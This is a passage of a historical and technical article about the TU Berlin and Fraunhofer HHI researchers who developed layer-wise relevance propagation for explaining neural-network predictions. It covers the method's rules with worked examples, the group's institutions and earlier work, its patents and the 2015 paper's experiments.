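# The Berlin relevance-propagation group: how TU Berlin and Fraunhofer HHI built a lasting centre of explainable AI

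## What is layer-wise relevance propagation, and who are the Berlin group?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. It passes the network's output score backwards, layer by layer, until each input has a share of it. Sebastian Bach (who later published as Sebastian Lapuschkin), Alexander Binder, Grégoire Montavon, Frederick Klauschen, Klaus-Robert Müller and Wojciech Samek presented it in the journal *PLOS ONE* in July 2015. LRP is part of explainable AI (XAI), research on making the decisions and inner workings of AI models understandable to people.

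The Berlin group consists of the researchers who developed LRP and later methods that build on it. They work at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin), the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) and the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD), and many hold posts at more than one.

### A score without reasons

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns a number for each category. If the number for "cat" is high enough, the answer is "cat". The number doesn't show which pixels produced it. In a linear model, each input's contribution is easy to read off, because the model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the products. A deep network repeats this step through many layers and applies a nonlinear function to the result each time. Samek, Arras and colleagues report in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional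 and Recurrent Neural Networks* that VGG-16, an image network common in research, has 138 million weights and needs about 15.5 billion elementary operations to classify one small picture.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* that a human expert cannot check a model's bare yes or no. In medicine, for example, pictures of tissue carry artefacts from the imaging or the labelling, and a model trained on few examples may learn to detect the artefacts instead of the disease. If the test images have the same artefacts, the model's accuracy will still look fine.

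An attribution method scores how much each part of the input contributed to one prediction. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a review by Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), sorts the common methods into four families. Surrogate methods fit a simple, readable model to the network's behaviour near one input. Occlusion methods hide parts of the input and record how far the prediction score falls. Gradient methods use how strongly that score reacts to small changes in each part of the input, often averaged over many points. The fourth family is LRP, which works through the network's layers.

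LRP aims to measure how much each neuron or input contributes to the output score, which is easy to confuse with how strongly the score would react if that neuron or input changed. Suppose a linear model gives a pixel a large weight, but the pixel's value is zero in a given picture. Changing the pixel would strongly affect the score, yet the pixel has added nothing to it. LRP calls the share of the score assigned to a neuron or input its relevance. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the category and negative relevance as evidence against it.

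Because every pixel has a relevance value, the result can be shown as a heatmap, an image that colours each pixel by its relevance. In one of their colour schemes, Bach and colleagues used yellow and red for positive values, green for values near zero and blue for negative ones. In an example from Samek, Arras and colleagues, the head and comb are the most relevant parts of a photograph of a rooster. Bach and colleagues scaled the colours by dividing all values by the largest absolute value in the picture. They warned that this scaling can amplify noise if the picture contains nothing of the category in question.

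### Conservation and the basic rule

LRP requires relevance to add up to the same total in every layer, a property called conservation. If the network's score is 6, the relevances of the neurons in the last hidden layer sum to 6, as do those in each earlier layer and those of the pixels. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, compared this to Kirchhoff's law for electric current, under which as much current leaves a junction as enters it. Each neuron passes back exactly as much relevance as it received, so the total is conserved in each layer and across the whole network. Conservation also lets a reader treat relevance as a share of the score.

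The basic rule of 2015 determines how a neuron divides its relevance among its inputs:

R(i←k) = R(k) · a(i)w(ik) / Σ(h) a(h)w(hk)

Here k is a neuron whose relevance R(k) is already known, and i is one of the neurons that feed into it. The activation a(i) is neuron i's output during the prediction, and w(ik) is the weight of the connection from i to k. Their product is what i contributed to k, and the denominator sums these contributions over all of k's inputs. So k passes its relevance down in proportion to what each input contributed, and R(i←k) is the "message" that i receives from k. A neuron usually feeds several neurons above it, and its own relevance is the sum of the messages from all of them.

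A very small network is enough to see the rule at work. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons A and B, and one output. The output is 6, of which A supplied 4 and B supplied 2, so A receives a relevance of 4 and B a relevance of 2. During the prediction A had received 3 from input 1 and 1 from input 2, while B had received −1 from input 1 and 3 from input 2. The rule then gives these messages:

| | To input 1 | To input 2 | Total |
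|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 4 · 3/4 = 3 | 4 · 1/4 = 1 | 4 |
| From B | 2 · (−1)/2 = −1 | 2 · 3/2 = 3 | 2 |
| Relevance | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Input 1 ends with 3 − 1 = 2 and input 2 with 1 + 3 = 4, so the total is still 6. Input 1's effect through B counted against the prediction because it lowered B from 3 to 2 while B was adding to the score, which is why that message is negative. Its effect through A was larger, so its overall relevance is positive. The sign of a message always depends on whether the neuron above raises or lowers the score. If B's relevance had been −2, input 1 would have received +1 for holding down a neuron that was itself lowering the score.

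In this example the messages happen to equal the original contributions, but they would not if B mattered more. If the connection from B to the output were three times as strong, B would supply 6 and the output would be 10. B would then divide a relevance of 6 into −3 and 9. Input 1 would end at 0, because its two effects cancel, and input 2 at 10, although neither the inputs nor their effects on B have changed. A picture of the neurons' activations therefore cannot replace LRP, because the activations in a lower layer don't depend on how the layers above use them.

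This rule is not the only one that conserves relevance. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that several formulas can satisfy, and they gave an example of a bad formula that does. It divides relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. For neuron B in the original example, it would give 0.5 to input 1 and 1.5 to input 2. These shares still add up to 2, but they no longer show that input 1 opposed B. Conservation guarantees only the total, and most of the later argument about attribution methods is about whether the relevance goes to the right inputs.

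The basic rule is also numerically unstable when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel. Suppose B had received −2.9 and 3, and still had a relevance of 2. The denominator is then 0.1 and the messages are −58 and 60. They add up to 2, as they should, but they would swamp everything else in the heatmap. Bach and colleagues offered variants of the rule to address this, one of which adds a small constant to the denominator but loses some relevance on the way down. Relevance is also lost through biases, the constant terms that neurons add regardless of their input. In practice, the relevances of the pixels therefore add up to roughly the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of such methods, points out that under certain LRP rules, an input that has no influence on the model can still receive relevance.

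LRP is fast. It needs about one backward pass through the network, and Samek, Arras and colleagues report hundreds of explanations per second on graphics processors. However, the user must have access to the inside of the model and choose a suitable rule for each type of layer, whereas a surrogate method such as LIME needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Because LRP depends on the model's structure, a new kind of model may need new rules, which is inconvenient but gives a research group more to work on. Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* lists several such extensions, including one for recurrent networks, which process sequences such as text, and one for a clustering method.

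### Three institutions

Müller holds the chair of machine learning at TU Berlin. A German university chair (*Lehrstuhl*) is an academic unit under one full professor, with its own academic and administrative staff. The professor manages a budget and normally has civil servant status for life, according to Research in Germany's *Professorship in Germany*, a guide for foreign applicants. New professors negotiate with the university over staff, rooms and equipment when they are appointed. In the department model of North America and Scandinavia, professors share rooms and equipment, and technical and administrative staff belong to the department. Specht, Hof and colleagues (2017), in *Replacing Professorial Chairs with Departments*, wanted Germany to adopt that model and blamed the chairs for rigid hierarchies and too few permanent posts. By their figures, professors made up 13% of full-time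 academic staff. Their critics could agree with them that, under the chair system, one person stays for decades and directs a staff who mostly come and go.

A Fraunhofer institute does applied research, much of it under contract. It belongs to the Fraunhofer Society, a nonprofit organisation with 74 institutes and independent research units in Germany. According to Fraunhofer, federal and state governments provide no more than a third of the society's contract research budget as standing funds, and it must compete for the rest from companies and public programmes. HHI is the Fraunhofer institute for telecommunications in Berlin and works on video, photonics and wireless communication as well as AI. Samek heads its AI department, and he and Lapuschkin head the explainable AI group there. On Fraunhofer HHI's page *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the group calls LRP a "world-leading method".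 The page also invites readers to get in touch about research and product development, so the phrase is partly advertising.

BIFOLD is a research institute for machine learning and data management, based at TU Berlin, with the Charité university hospital as its institutional partner. It grew out of two federally funded centres in 2019, the Berlin Big Data Center and the Berlin Center for Machine Learning. Unlike them, it has permanent funding, from the state of Berlin and the federal research ministry. BIFOLD has 14 research groups, more than 150 employees and a graduate school. Several groups work on databases and data streams and have little to do with explainable AI. Müller is one of BIFOLD's directors. The institute also appoints fellows from other institutions, including Samek, whose department is at HHI.

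These institutions overlap so much that it makes little sense to credit LRP to any one of them. On the 2020 review, Samek listed HHI and BIFOLD as his affiliations, Montavon listed TU Berlin and BIFOLD, and Müller listed TU Berlin, BIFOLD, Korea University and a Max Planck institute. The overlap also affects how the institutions describe their own history. Fraunhofer HHI's 2025 retrospective, *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, credits the 2015 method to researchers at "TU Berlin/BIFOLD" and HHI, although BIFOLD did not exist until four years after the method was published. It also calls LRP the first method to explain the decisions of neural networks systematically. That claim depends heavily on the word "systematically", since Bach and colleagues themselves discussed earlier work that traced a network's decisions back to the pixels by other means.

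### In what sense a school

These researchers can reasonably be called a school, like the schools of painting or economics, because they share a method that they continue to extend and have a line of teachers and students. Samek, for example, received his doctorate in machine learning from TU Berlin in 2014, according to BIFOLD's *Prof. Dr. Wojciech Samek*. He is now a professor there and has his own research group at HHI.

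Above all, they keep writing together. All six 2015 authors except Klauschen also wrote *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016), although Binder had a post in Singapore by then. The same five wrote the overview *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Montavon, Binder and colleagues), and four of them wrote the 2020 review with Christopher Anders of TU Berlin. Samek and Müller have also edited two books on explainable AI, each with other colleagues, according to the science news service idw. In the 2020 review, the authors acknowledged their own point of view, describing their account of the field as "slightly biased" and saying that they often drew on their own work.

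However, "school" is an observer's term. In their retrospectives, Fraunhofer HHI and BIFOLD refer to researchers and research teams. The Berlin group has no formal membership, and its boundaries are uncertain. It clearly includes a doctoral student at HHI who extends LRP, but not a database researcher at BIFOLD. Binder still belonged after he was no longer based in Berlin, because he shared the group's method and co-authored papers with its members.

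## What did the group work on before 2015?

Before LRP, the researchers around Müller built classifiers for brain signals, molecules and photographs. Most of these classifiers were non-linear, and by 2009 some of the group were trying to explain individual predictions. People often moved between these problems. Motoaki Kawanabe of Fraunhofer FIRST co-wrote the group's 2009 paper on explanation and also worked on classifying photographs with Binder and Samek, who later co-wrote the LRP paper.

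### Müller's route to the TU Berlin chair

Müller studied physics in Karlsruhe and received his doctorate in computer science there in 1992. He then went to Berlin as a postdoctoral researcher at GMD FIRST, part of Germany's national research centre for computer science. According to TU Berlin, he began building the Intelligent Data Analysis group at GMD FIRST before he left in 1994 for the University of Tokyo, where he worked in the laboratory of the neural network theorist Shun-ichi Amari. Google Research's *Klaus-Robert Müller* dates the group's founding to 1995, when he returned and became its head. He led it until 2008, by which time GMD FIRST had become Fraunhofer FIRST.

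He became a professor at the University of Potsdam in 1999 and took the chair of machine learning at TU Berlin in 2006. For nine years he held a university post while running a department at a research institute, much as Samek does today at TU Berlin and HHI.

The group's main tools in these years were kernel methods. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two data points are. The best-known kernel method, the support vector machine (SVM), scores a new data point x by comparing it with the training examples:

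f(x) = b + Σ(i) α(i) k(x(i), x)

Here k(x(i), x) is the similarity between x and training example i, α(i) is a learned weight that can be positive or negative, and b is a constant. With a suitable kernel, an SVM can separate classes that a straight line can't. But the model has a weight for each training example instead of one for each input, so a user can't tell from the weights which inputs mattered.

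In its profile *Professor Dr Klaus-Robert Müller*, the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, calls Müller's work on support vector machines (SVMs) a key basis for today's deep learning. This seems generous, since kernel methods such as SVMs were rivals to deep networks for years. But Müller also knew neural networks well, and in 1998 he co-wrote *Efficient BackProp*, a guide to training them, with Yann LeCun, Léon Bottou and Genevieve Orr.

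Much of Müller's applied work was on brain–computer interfaces. Electrodes on a person's scalp record brain activity, and a learning algorithm translates the recording into commands for a device. The system has to be calibrated for each user because everyone's signals are different. Leopoldina reports that Müller's team cut calibration time from hours to less than 20 minutes.

Neuroscientists who used classifiers had a practical reason to want explanations well before deep networks became common. An accurate classifier may be enough to steer a device, but a neuroscientist who trains one to tell two mental states apart usually wants to know which brain activity distinguishes them. The classifier might also be accurate for the wrong reason, because scalp electrodes pick up eye and muscle movements too. Rasmussen, Schmah and colleagues wrote in *Visualization of Nonlinear Classification Models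 in Neuroimaging* (2012) that the lack of established ways to interpret non-linear kernel methods had held back their use on brain images.

### The gradient as an explanation

The group designed its own method to identify which features of a single data point had most influenced its classification. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) presented it in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* and applied it to drug discovery. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the paper in June 2010. Müller was the last of its six authors, five of whom worked at TU Berlin.

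Feature selection methods could already rank inputs by their importance across a whole data set, but such a ranking can hide differences between individual predictions. In one of the paper's toy examples, the positive class fills a triangle in the plane. Both coordinates matter equally overall, but near two of the triangle's sides only one of them affects the prediction. The abstract overstates the paper's novelty by claiming that only decision trees could explain single predictions at the time. The paper's own review of earlier work includes two methods from 2008 that did so by leaving features out and measuring how the prediction changed.

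Baehrens and colleagues start from a classifier that outputs p(x), the probability that a data point x belongs to the positive class. Their explanation of the prediction for a point x₀ is the gradient of this probability:

η(x₀) = ∇p(x) at x = x₀

The gradient has one entry for each feature. The entry is positive if a small increase in the feature would raise the probability, and negative if the increase would lower it. The size of the entry shows how strong the effect is. If the entry is 0.2, for example, raising the feature by 0.1 raises the probability by about 0.02.

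The researchers derived an exact formula for the gradient of Gaussian process classification, a kernel method that outputs probabilities. An SVM's score is not a probability, and its gradient can mislead. The score tends towards zero far from the training data, so on the outer side of a class, the gradient can suggest that a point would fit the class better if it moved towards the other class.

To get round this, the authors built a second classifier that imitates the first. The original classifier labels a set of points, and each point then gets a bell-shaped bump k centred on it. The estimated probability of class c at x is the share of the bumps' total height there that comes from points labelled c:

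p̂(c | x) = Σ(i labelled c) k(x − x(i)) / Σ(all i) k(x − x(i))

Statisticians call this a Parzen window estimator. Its only setting is the width of the bumps, and the authors chose the width at which the imitation disagreed least with the original classifier. They then took the gradient of the imitation. The method needs only the labels a classifier assigns, so it works for any classifier. It also gives exactly the same explanation for two classifiers that assign the same labels, however differently they work inside.

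The group tried the method on three data sets. The smallest was a classic set of measurements of 150 iris flowers, on which they trained a classifier to separate *Iris versicolor* from two other species. The gradients showed that *Iris setosa* differs from *versicolor* in having smaller petals, and *Iris virginica* in having larger ones. The classifier therefore gave both species the same label ("not *versicolor*") for opposite reasons, which a single ranking of features could not have shown.

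They also trained an SVM to tell handwritten twos from eights in 16 × 16 pixel images. The gradient has an entry for each pixel, so they could display it as a picture, as Bach and colleagues later did with relevance. For one of the twos, the picture marked the missing strokes that would turn it into an eight. The results were weaker on digits outside the training set, and for some digits, moving along the gradient never produced the other class.

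The most demanding test was on 6,512 chemical compounds, some of which cause mutations in DNA. The model's input was the number of times each of 142 molecular substructures appeared in a compound. When the researchers ranked the substructures by average gradient, nine of ten already known to cause mutations were near the top, and five known to counteract mutations were near the bottom. The tenth mutation-causing substructure came 81st, which the researchers attributed to its rarity in the data.

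Epoxides, a group of substructures, usually make a compound mutagenic, but chemists had known since 1983 that they do not have this effect in steroids. Nobody had given the model this fact, yet its gradients for epoxides were just below zero for almost all steroids and positive for almost all other compounds. This is good evidence that the gradients could recover real chemistry from a model, although the researchers could recognise it only because they already knew the answer. They found a similar but less clear pattern for another substructure, aliphatic nitrosamine, and knew of no discussion of it in the pharmaceutical literature.

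Researchers in Denmark were using derivatives in a similar way on brain scans. In *Visualization of nonlinear kernel models in neuroimaging by sensitivity maps*, Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues (2011), including Lars Kai Hansen of the Technical University of Denmark, studied classifiers that infer what a person is looking at from their brain activity. Their sensitivity maps summarise which parts of the brain a model responds to overall, whereas the Berlin method explains one prediction at a time. These first maps ignored the direction of the effect, but a 2012 paper by Rasmussen and colleagues added signs and showed how a classifier works in different parts of its input space.

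### What a gradient leaves out

A gradient shows how to change the input to change the prediction. Baehrens and colleagues described their results this way, writing that the explanations "tell us how to edit our example digits". For a 2 that could become an 8, some of the important pixels were blank, in places where an 8 would have a stroke.

A gradient can be zero even for inputs that contributed a lot to the score. Suppose a model adds two inputs and caps the total at 1. If the inputs are 0.9 and 0.6, the score is 1, and it stays at 1 if either input changes slightly. The gradient is therefore zero for both, although the score would be 0 without them. LRP's basic rule would divide the score in proportion to the inputs, assigning them 0.6 and 0.4.

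Baehrens and colleagues knew of this problem. In one of their examples, a cluster of one class lies between two clusters of the other, and only the horizontal position decides the class. The probability peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so the gradient is zero where the classifier is most certain. They suggested using second derivatives there. These show that the horizontal direction matters, but they can't give its influence a sign, since moving left and moving right have the same effect. This remedy also fails if the probability is flat across a whole region.

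Bach and colleagues generalised the objection in 2015, arguing that a function's value at a point has no direct relationship to its gradient there. They also wanted to explain a prediction relative to the decision boundary, where the classifier is undecided, and the gradient need not point to the nearest part of that boundary. They concluded that derivatives at the prediction point were "not useful for achieving our aim".

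Müller was an author of both papers, so he was in effect criticising his own earlier method. But whether the criticism applies depends on what the explanation is for. A chemist who wants to alter a molecule so that it no longer causes mutations needs to know what would change the prediction, and the gradient is the better tool for that.

Four of the 2009 authors had meanwhile tried a method that came closer to breaking down the score. Hansen, Baehrens and colleagues (2011), in *Visual Interpretation of Kernel-Based Prediction Models*, showed users the training examples that had contributed most to each prediction. This approach suits kernel models because their score is a sum with one term for each training example. In a questionnaire study with 71 participants, the display made people significantly better at telling the model's correct predictions of mutagenicity from its incorrect ones.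 The study tested usefulness more directly than a comparison with known chemistry.

### Labelling photographs

Binder, Samek and Kawanabe worked with Müller on image annotation, the automatic labelling of photographs. The Federal Ministry of Economics and Technology funded them through THESEUS, a research programme whose goals included services for multimedia and science. In their chapter on the project, *Machine Learning for Visual Concept Recognition and Ranking for Images*, Binder, Samek and colleagues thanked Ralf Schäfer of Fraunhofer HHI for his collaboration. They thus had a contact at HHI before Samek built his own group there.

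Their classifiers used bag-of-words features, then the dominant way to describe an image for recognition. The name comes from text analysis, where a program can represent a document by how often each word occurs and ignore the order. For images, the method has three stages:

1. The program picks many small, overlapping regions of the image and computes a list of numbers for each, called a local feature. The usual choice, SIFT, describes the directions of the edges in the region.
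2. During training, the program groups the local features from many images into clusters. The centre of each cluster becomes a "visual word", and together the visual words form a vocabulary.
3. For a new image, each local feature votes for the visual words that it most resembles. The votes add up to a list with one number for each visual word, typically several thousand numbers in all, and an SVM classifies the image from this list.

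The list leaves out most information about where things are in the image. This makes it robust when objects move or are partly hidden, but some of the lost information is useful, so the Berlin team added separate lists for the quarters and thirds of an image to keep some of it.

A common scheme for weighting votes made them shrink with distance at one fixed rate, which works badly when some clusters are much wider than others. In *The joint submission of the TU Berlin and Fraunhofer FIRST (TUBFI)*, Binder, Samek and colleagues (2011) instead ranked the visual words by distance and weighted the votes by rank. The nearest word received a vote of 1/2.4 (about 0.42), the next 1/2.4² (about 0.17), and so on up to the eighth.

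This paper describes the team's entry to ImageCLEF 2011, an annual competition in image retrieval. The organisers, Nowak, Nagel and Liebetrau, supplied 8,000 labelled Flickr photographs for training and 10,000 others for the test, as described in *The CLEF 2011 Photo Annotation and Concept-based Retrieval Tasks* (2011). Entrants had to score each test photograph for 99 concepts, which ranged from objects such as cats and vehicles to vague concepts such as "boring". The team's paper cites Samek under his earlier surname, Wojcikiewicz, which appears on some of his papers up to 2011.

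No single description of an image suits all of these concepts, so the team computed dozens, which differed in their colour channels and in how they chose the regions. Each description gave a kernel, and the team used multiple kernel learning to find a weighted combination of kernels for each concept. In its best purely visual entry, the team also used the outputs of classifiers for 12 general concepts, such as sky, water and indoor scenes, as further inputs for the rest.

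The team came first among the purely visual entries and first overall. The measure was mean average precision, which is high when the correct photographs rank near the top for each concept. The margins were small:

| Type of entry | Best Berlin entry | Best entry by another team |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | 38.85 | 38.24 |
| Images and user tags | 44.34 | 43.70 |

Binder and colleagues said that a score of 44 left much room for improvement. They had also chosen the best of several classifiers separately for each concept, so they couldn't say precisely how much each technique had helped. The result and the team's third place at ImageCLEF in 2009 show that it could compete with the best groups in the field, but not that it had a clearly better method.

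Entrants in the competition were rewarded for correct rankings and didn't have to explain them. In the THESEUS chapter, Binder and colleagues named three open problems: combining images with other data, modelling the relations between concepts and coping with a changing world. The list included neither explanation nor deep networks, although Müller began a project on deep networks in 2012 with money from the German Research Foundation (DFG), according to Leopoldina.

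Bag-of-words classifiers were well suited to explanation because the program records which region each local feature came from, even though the final list of numbers contains little information about position. In 2015, before they turned to neural networks, Bach and colleagues used this to trace a score back from the visual words to the local features and then to the pixels. Bag-of-words models were still popular then and, in the researchers' experience, worked well on small data sets, where neural networks might fit the training examples too closely.

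## How was the method made, and what did the 2015 paper show?

Bach and colleagues submitted their paper to *PLOS ONE* on 19 May 2014. The journal accepted it on 15 May 2015 and published it on 10 July. The published version cites work from December 2014, so they were still revising the text during the review. The 46-page paper covers both the bag-of-words models that the group had used for years and the neural networks that were replacing them.

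### Six authors

The authors had different backgrounds. The paper cites several of Binder's earlier articles on classifying images, some written with Samek and Müller. Montavon had edited the second edition of *Neural Networks: Tricks of the Trade* (2012) with Genevieve Orr and Müller. Samek had also worked on image annotation, though his funding for the paper came from a project on brain–computer interfaces. Müller had co-written the 2009 paper on gradients as explanations. Klauschen worked at the Charité and had collaborated with Binder and Müller on analysing biological images.

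Sebastian Bach's earlier expertise is harder to establish because the paper cites no previous work by him. (The F. R. Bach in the reference list is a different researcher.) Sebastian Bach began to publish as Sebastian Lapuschkin in 2016. In April of that year, *Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Single-Trial EEG Classification* (Sturm, Bach and colleagues, 2016) still used his old name, but Samek and colleagues later cited the journal version under the new one.

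The journal's contribution statement credits all six authors with designing the experiments and writing the paper. It divides the rest of the work as follows:

| Author | Affiliations in 2015 | Theory | Ran experiments | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | HHI, TU Berlin | Yes | Yes | Digits, bag-of-words |
| Binder | TU Berlin, Singapore University of Technology and Design | Yes | Yes | ImageNet network, bag-of-words |
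| Montavon | TU Berlin | Yes | Yes | Digits |
| Klauschen | Charité | No | No | None |
| Müller | TU Berlin, Korea University | No | No | None |
| Samek | HHI, TU Berlin | Yes | No | None |

Bach and Binder share first authorship as equal contributors. BIFOLD's 2025 retrospective says Müller and Samek led the team, which is compatible with the statement because leading a team and conceiving a theory are different jobs. Klauschen probably contributed his knowledge of medical images, but this is a guess, and the paper has no experiment on such images. The statement also does not specify which of the four theorists first thought of conserving relevance.

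### Two patent applications

The 2015 paper declares two patent applications. Binder, Klauschen and Müller already had one pending for the pixel-wise visualisation of bag-of-words features, with an international publication number from 2013. It probably belongs with the US application by Binder, Kawanabe and colleagues (2015), *Method and System for the Automatic Analysis of an Image*, which concerns images of biological samples and names all three and Kawanabe as inventors. If so, some of the group were tracing predictions back to pixels in biological images before they submitted the LRP paper. This suggests that the bag-of-words half of the method came first, but no source confirms it.

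Fraunhofer and TU Berlin filed the second application, for LRP itself, on 20 March 2015, while the paper was under review. According to the European Patent Office's *Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Network* (2021), the European patent was granted on 28 July 2021, and the same family includes filings in Brazil, Canada, China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States.

The US version, by Bach, Binder and colleagues (2018), *Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Networks*, names all the paper's authors except Klauschen as inventors. Its very broad first claim covers any apparatus that uses a distribution function to pass a network's score backwards from neuron to neuron. Conservation appears only in the second claim. Later claims extend to audio, text and social networks, and to uses such as compressing a picture less heavily where its relevance is high. In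 *PLOS ONE*, Bach, Montavon and Samek, all inventors on this application, declared no competing interests, but the same declaration disclosed the filing.

### A definition by constraints

The constraints by which Bach and colleagues defined LRP are two conditions on the messages R(i←k) that each neuron k sends down to its inputs i:

R(i) = Σ(k) R(i←k), summed over all neurons k that i feeds into

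R(k) = Σ(i) R(i←k), summed over all inputs i of k

Together they guarantee conservation, because the messages between two layers add up to the total relevance of either layer. The paper also suggests an optional condition that an input that contributes more to a neuron should not receive less of that neuron's relevance.

The definition was general enough for the authors to treat a bag-of-words classifier as a network whose layers are the pixels, the local features, the visual words and the final score. For some kernels, such as the histogram intersection kernel, the score splits exactly into one term for each visual word. The method divides each word's relevance among the local features in proportion to their votes for that word, and each feature's share equally among the pixels it covers. A visual word missing from the picture can still affect the score. Since no local feature voted for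 it, the method spreads its relevance evenly over all of them.

However, LRP as a whole is hard to test, because a defender can replace a rule that gives a misleading heatmap and keep the framework. Bach and colleagues accepted that the framework allows more than one rule, and left the choice to the user or to future work.

### Taylor decomposition, the alternative

The paper also contains a second method for dividing a score among pixels. It uses a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by a linear one. The user first finds a root point x₀, an input for which the score is zero and the classifier is therefore undecided. The relevance of pixel d is then

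R(d) = (x(d) − x₀(d)) · ∂f/∂x(d), with the derivative taken at x₀

This explains the score as the result of moving from x₀ to the actual picture x. Unlike the group's 2009 method, it uses the gradient at the root point x₀ and multiplies it by the change in each pixel's value.

The explanation depends on the choice of root point, even for a very simple model. Suppose the score is f = 2x₁ + x₂ − 4 and the input is (3, 2), which gives f = 4. With the root point (2, 0), x₁ and x₂ each have a relevance of 2. With the root point (1, 2), x₁ has a relevance of 4 and x₂ has none. In both cases, the relevances add up to the score of 4.

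Bach and colleagues wanted a root point close to the input, because the linear approximation gets worse with distance. But in a neural network, tiny changes to a picture can alter the output, so the search may end at a picture that looks identical to the original, and a person can't learn anything from the difference between the two. They also considered searching along the straight line from the picture to its nearest neighbour in another class. But natural images are so varied that the nearest neighbour is usually far away, and the points in between don't resemble real photographs.

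LRP avoids the problem because it needs no second picture. The group still used Taylor decomposition where LRP had no exact formula, for example in the top layer of SVMs whose kernels don't split into a sum over visual words. They also proposed it for network layers that normalise neighbouring neurons against each other. In later work on "deep Taylor decomposition", the group applied a Taylor expansion to one neuron at a time and derived an LRP rule from it.

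### The ε and α–β rules

The basic LRP rule can produce huge messages when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel. Bach and colleagues offered two remedies. Write z(ik) = a(i)w(ik) for what input i contributes to neuron k, and z(k) for the sum of these contributions plus the bias. The first remedy, now known as the ε rule, moves the denominator away from zero:

R(i←k) = R(k) · z(ik) / (z(k) + ε) if z(k) ≥ 0, and R(k) · z(ik) / (z(k) − ε) if z(k) < 0

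The constant ε, called the stabiliser, absorbs some of the relevance. The larger it is, the less relevance reaches the pixels.

The α–β rule separates the contributions that raise the neuron from those that lower it:

R(i←k) = R(k) · (α · z(ik)⁺/z(k)⁺ + β · z(ik)⁻/z(k)⁻), where α + β = 1

Here z(ik)⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and z(k)⁺ is the sum of all the positive contributions. The terms marked ⁻ are defined the same way for negative contributions. This rule loses no relevance except what the bias absorbs.

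Consider again a neuron with a relevance of 2, no bias and two inputs that contribute −2.9 and 3. The rules divide its relevance very differently:

| Rule | To the input contributing −2.9 | To the input contributing 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | −58 | 60 | 2 |
| ε = 0.1 | −29 | 30 | 1 |
| ε = 100 | −0.058 | 0.060 | 0.002 |
| α = 2, β = −1 | −2 | 4 | 2 |

Both remedies reduce negative relevance. With a large ε, the heatmaps in the paper were coarser and had fewer negative areas. The authors attributed this to most negative messages coming from neurons whose inputs nearly cancel, which the stabiliser dampens most. They called this argument qualitative and had checked it on only a few images.

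Under the α–β rule, the user fixes the proportion of negative relevance in advance. With β = −1, any neuron that has inputs of both kinds sends out half as much negative relevance as positive. In the example, the opposing input would receive −2 even if it had contributed only −0.01, so the amount of blue in such a heatmap is a poor guide to the strength of the opposing evidence. The authors defended the setting for rectified neurons, the most common kind in image networks. They reasoned that these neurons are active only if their total input is positive, so it is reasonable for positive relevance to outweigh negative.

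Some settings of α and β are clearly wrong for this purpose. The 2015 paper sets both to 1/2 to illustrate the conservation formula. This setting would give each input in the example a relevance of 1, so the opposing input would count as evidence for the prediction. That would violate the paper's requirement that negative contributions have negative relevance. The paper's experiments on photographs did not use this setting.

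In 2016, Samek and colleagues wrote the rule with a minus sign before β, so that α − β = 1 and the setting above becomes α = 2, β = 1. They recommended this setting for a wide range of networks because it gave "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps". This is a weak reason, since a sharp heatmap can be wrong. They also conceded that no single rule suits every model and data set.

### Shapes and photographs

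A heatmap is hard to judge without knowing what the classifier relies on, so the first experiment used artificial pictures of polygons and circles. The training pictures were 102 × 102 pixels and counted as positive if they contained at least one polygon, with or without circles. The classifier was an SVM on bag-of-words features, so the researchers used Taylor decomposition for its top layer and LRP for the layers below.

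For the test, they cut a larger picture into overlapping tiles and averaged the tiles' heatmaps. The polygons received positive relevance, the circles weakly negative relevance and the empty areas close to zero. The method located the shapes even though the classifier had been trained with only one label for each picture. The positions were blurred because the larger local features were 36 pixels wide and spread their relevance to the area around each shape.

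The second experiment used photographs from PASCAL VOC 2009, an image classification competition. The classifiers combined three histogram intersection kernels, for which LRP can divide the score exactly among visual words. The heatmaps often matched what a person would look for. For the category "person", faces and hands scored highly, but the hair of a woman facing away from the camera did not.

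Other results were less expected. Blue sky seemed to count as evidence for an aeroplane, as participants in the PASCAL workshops had already suspected, while the aeroplanes' tails consistently received negative relevance. In one picture of a cat, wood and plaster that resembled fur in colour and texture scored positively. These results were useful hints about the classifiers' mistakes, but the authors drew them from a few pictures they had chosen and interpreted themselves, and they did not test, for example, whether removing the sky would change the prediction.

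### Handwritten digits

The researchers then applied the method to neural networks that classified MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. With only ten simple categories, a person can tell what should count for or against each one. The first network classified 98.25% of the test digits correctly. When the researchers looked for evidence that a 2 was a 6, the lower part of the digit had positive relevance, but the arc at the top, which a 6 lacks, had enough negative relevance to make the total score negative.

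They trained a larger network, with three hidden layers of 1,296 neurons, on digits shifted by up to four pixels and overlaid with noise. They wanted the network to rely on a digit's shape instead of its exact position. They coded white pixels as −1 and black ones as 1 so that blank areas could also contribute to the score. After a million training steps, the network reached 99.2% accuracy.

The method's heatmaps gave high relevance to some blank pixels. For example, the gap at the top of a 4 was strong evidence for a 4 and against a 9, because a 9 has a stroke there. Networks with two different activation functions produced similar heatmaps, as one would hope from a rule that doesn't use the function's gradient. The heatmaps of a network trained for only 10,000 steps, with about 97% accuracy, spread relevance over larger areas.

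### The pixel-flipping test

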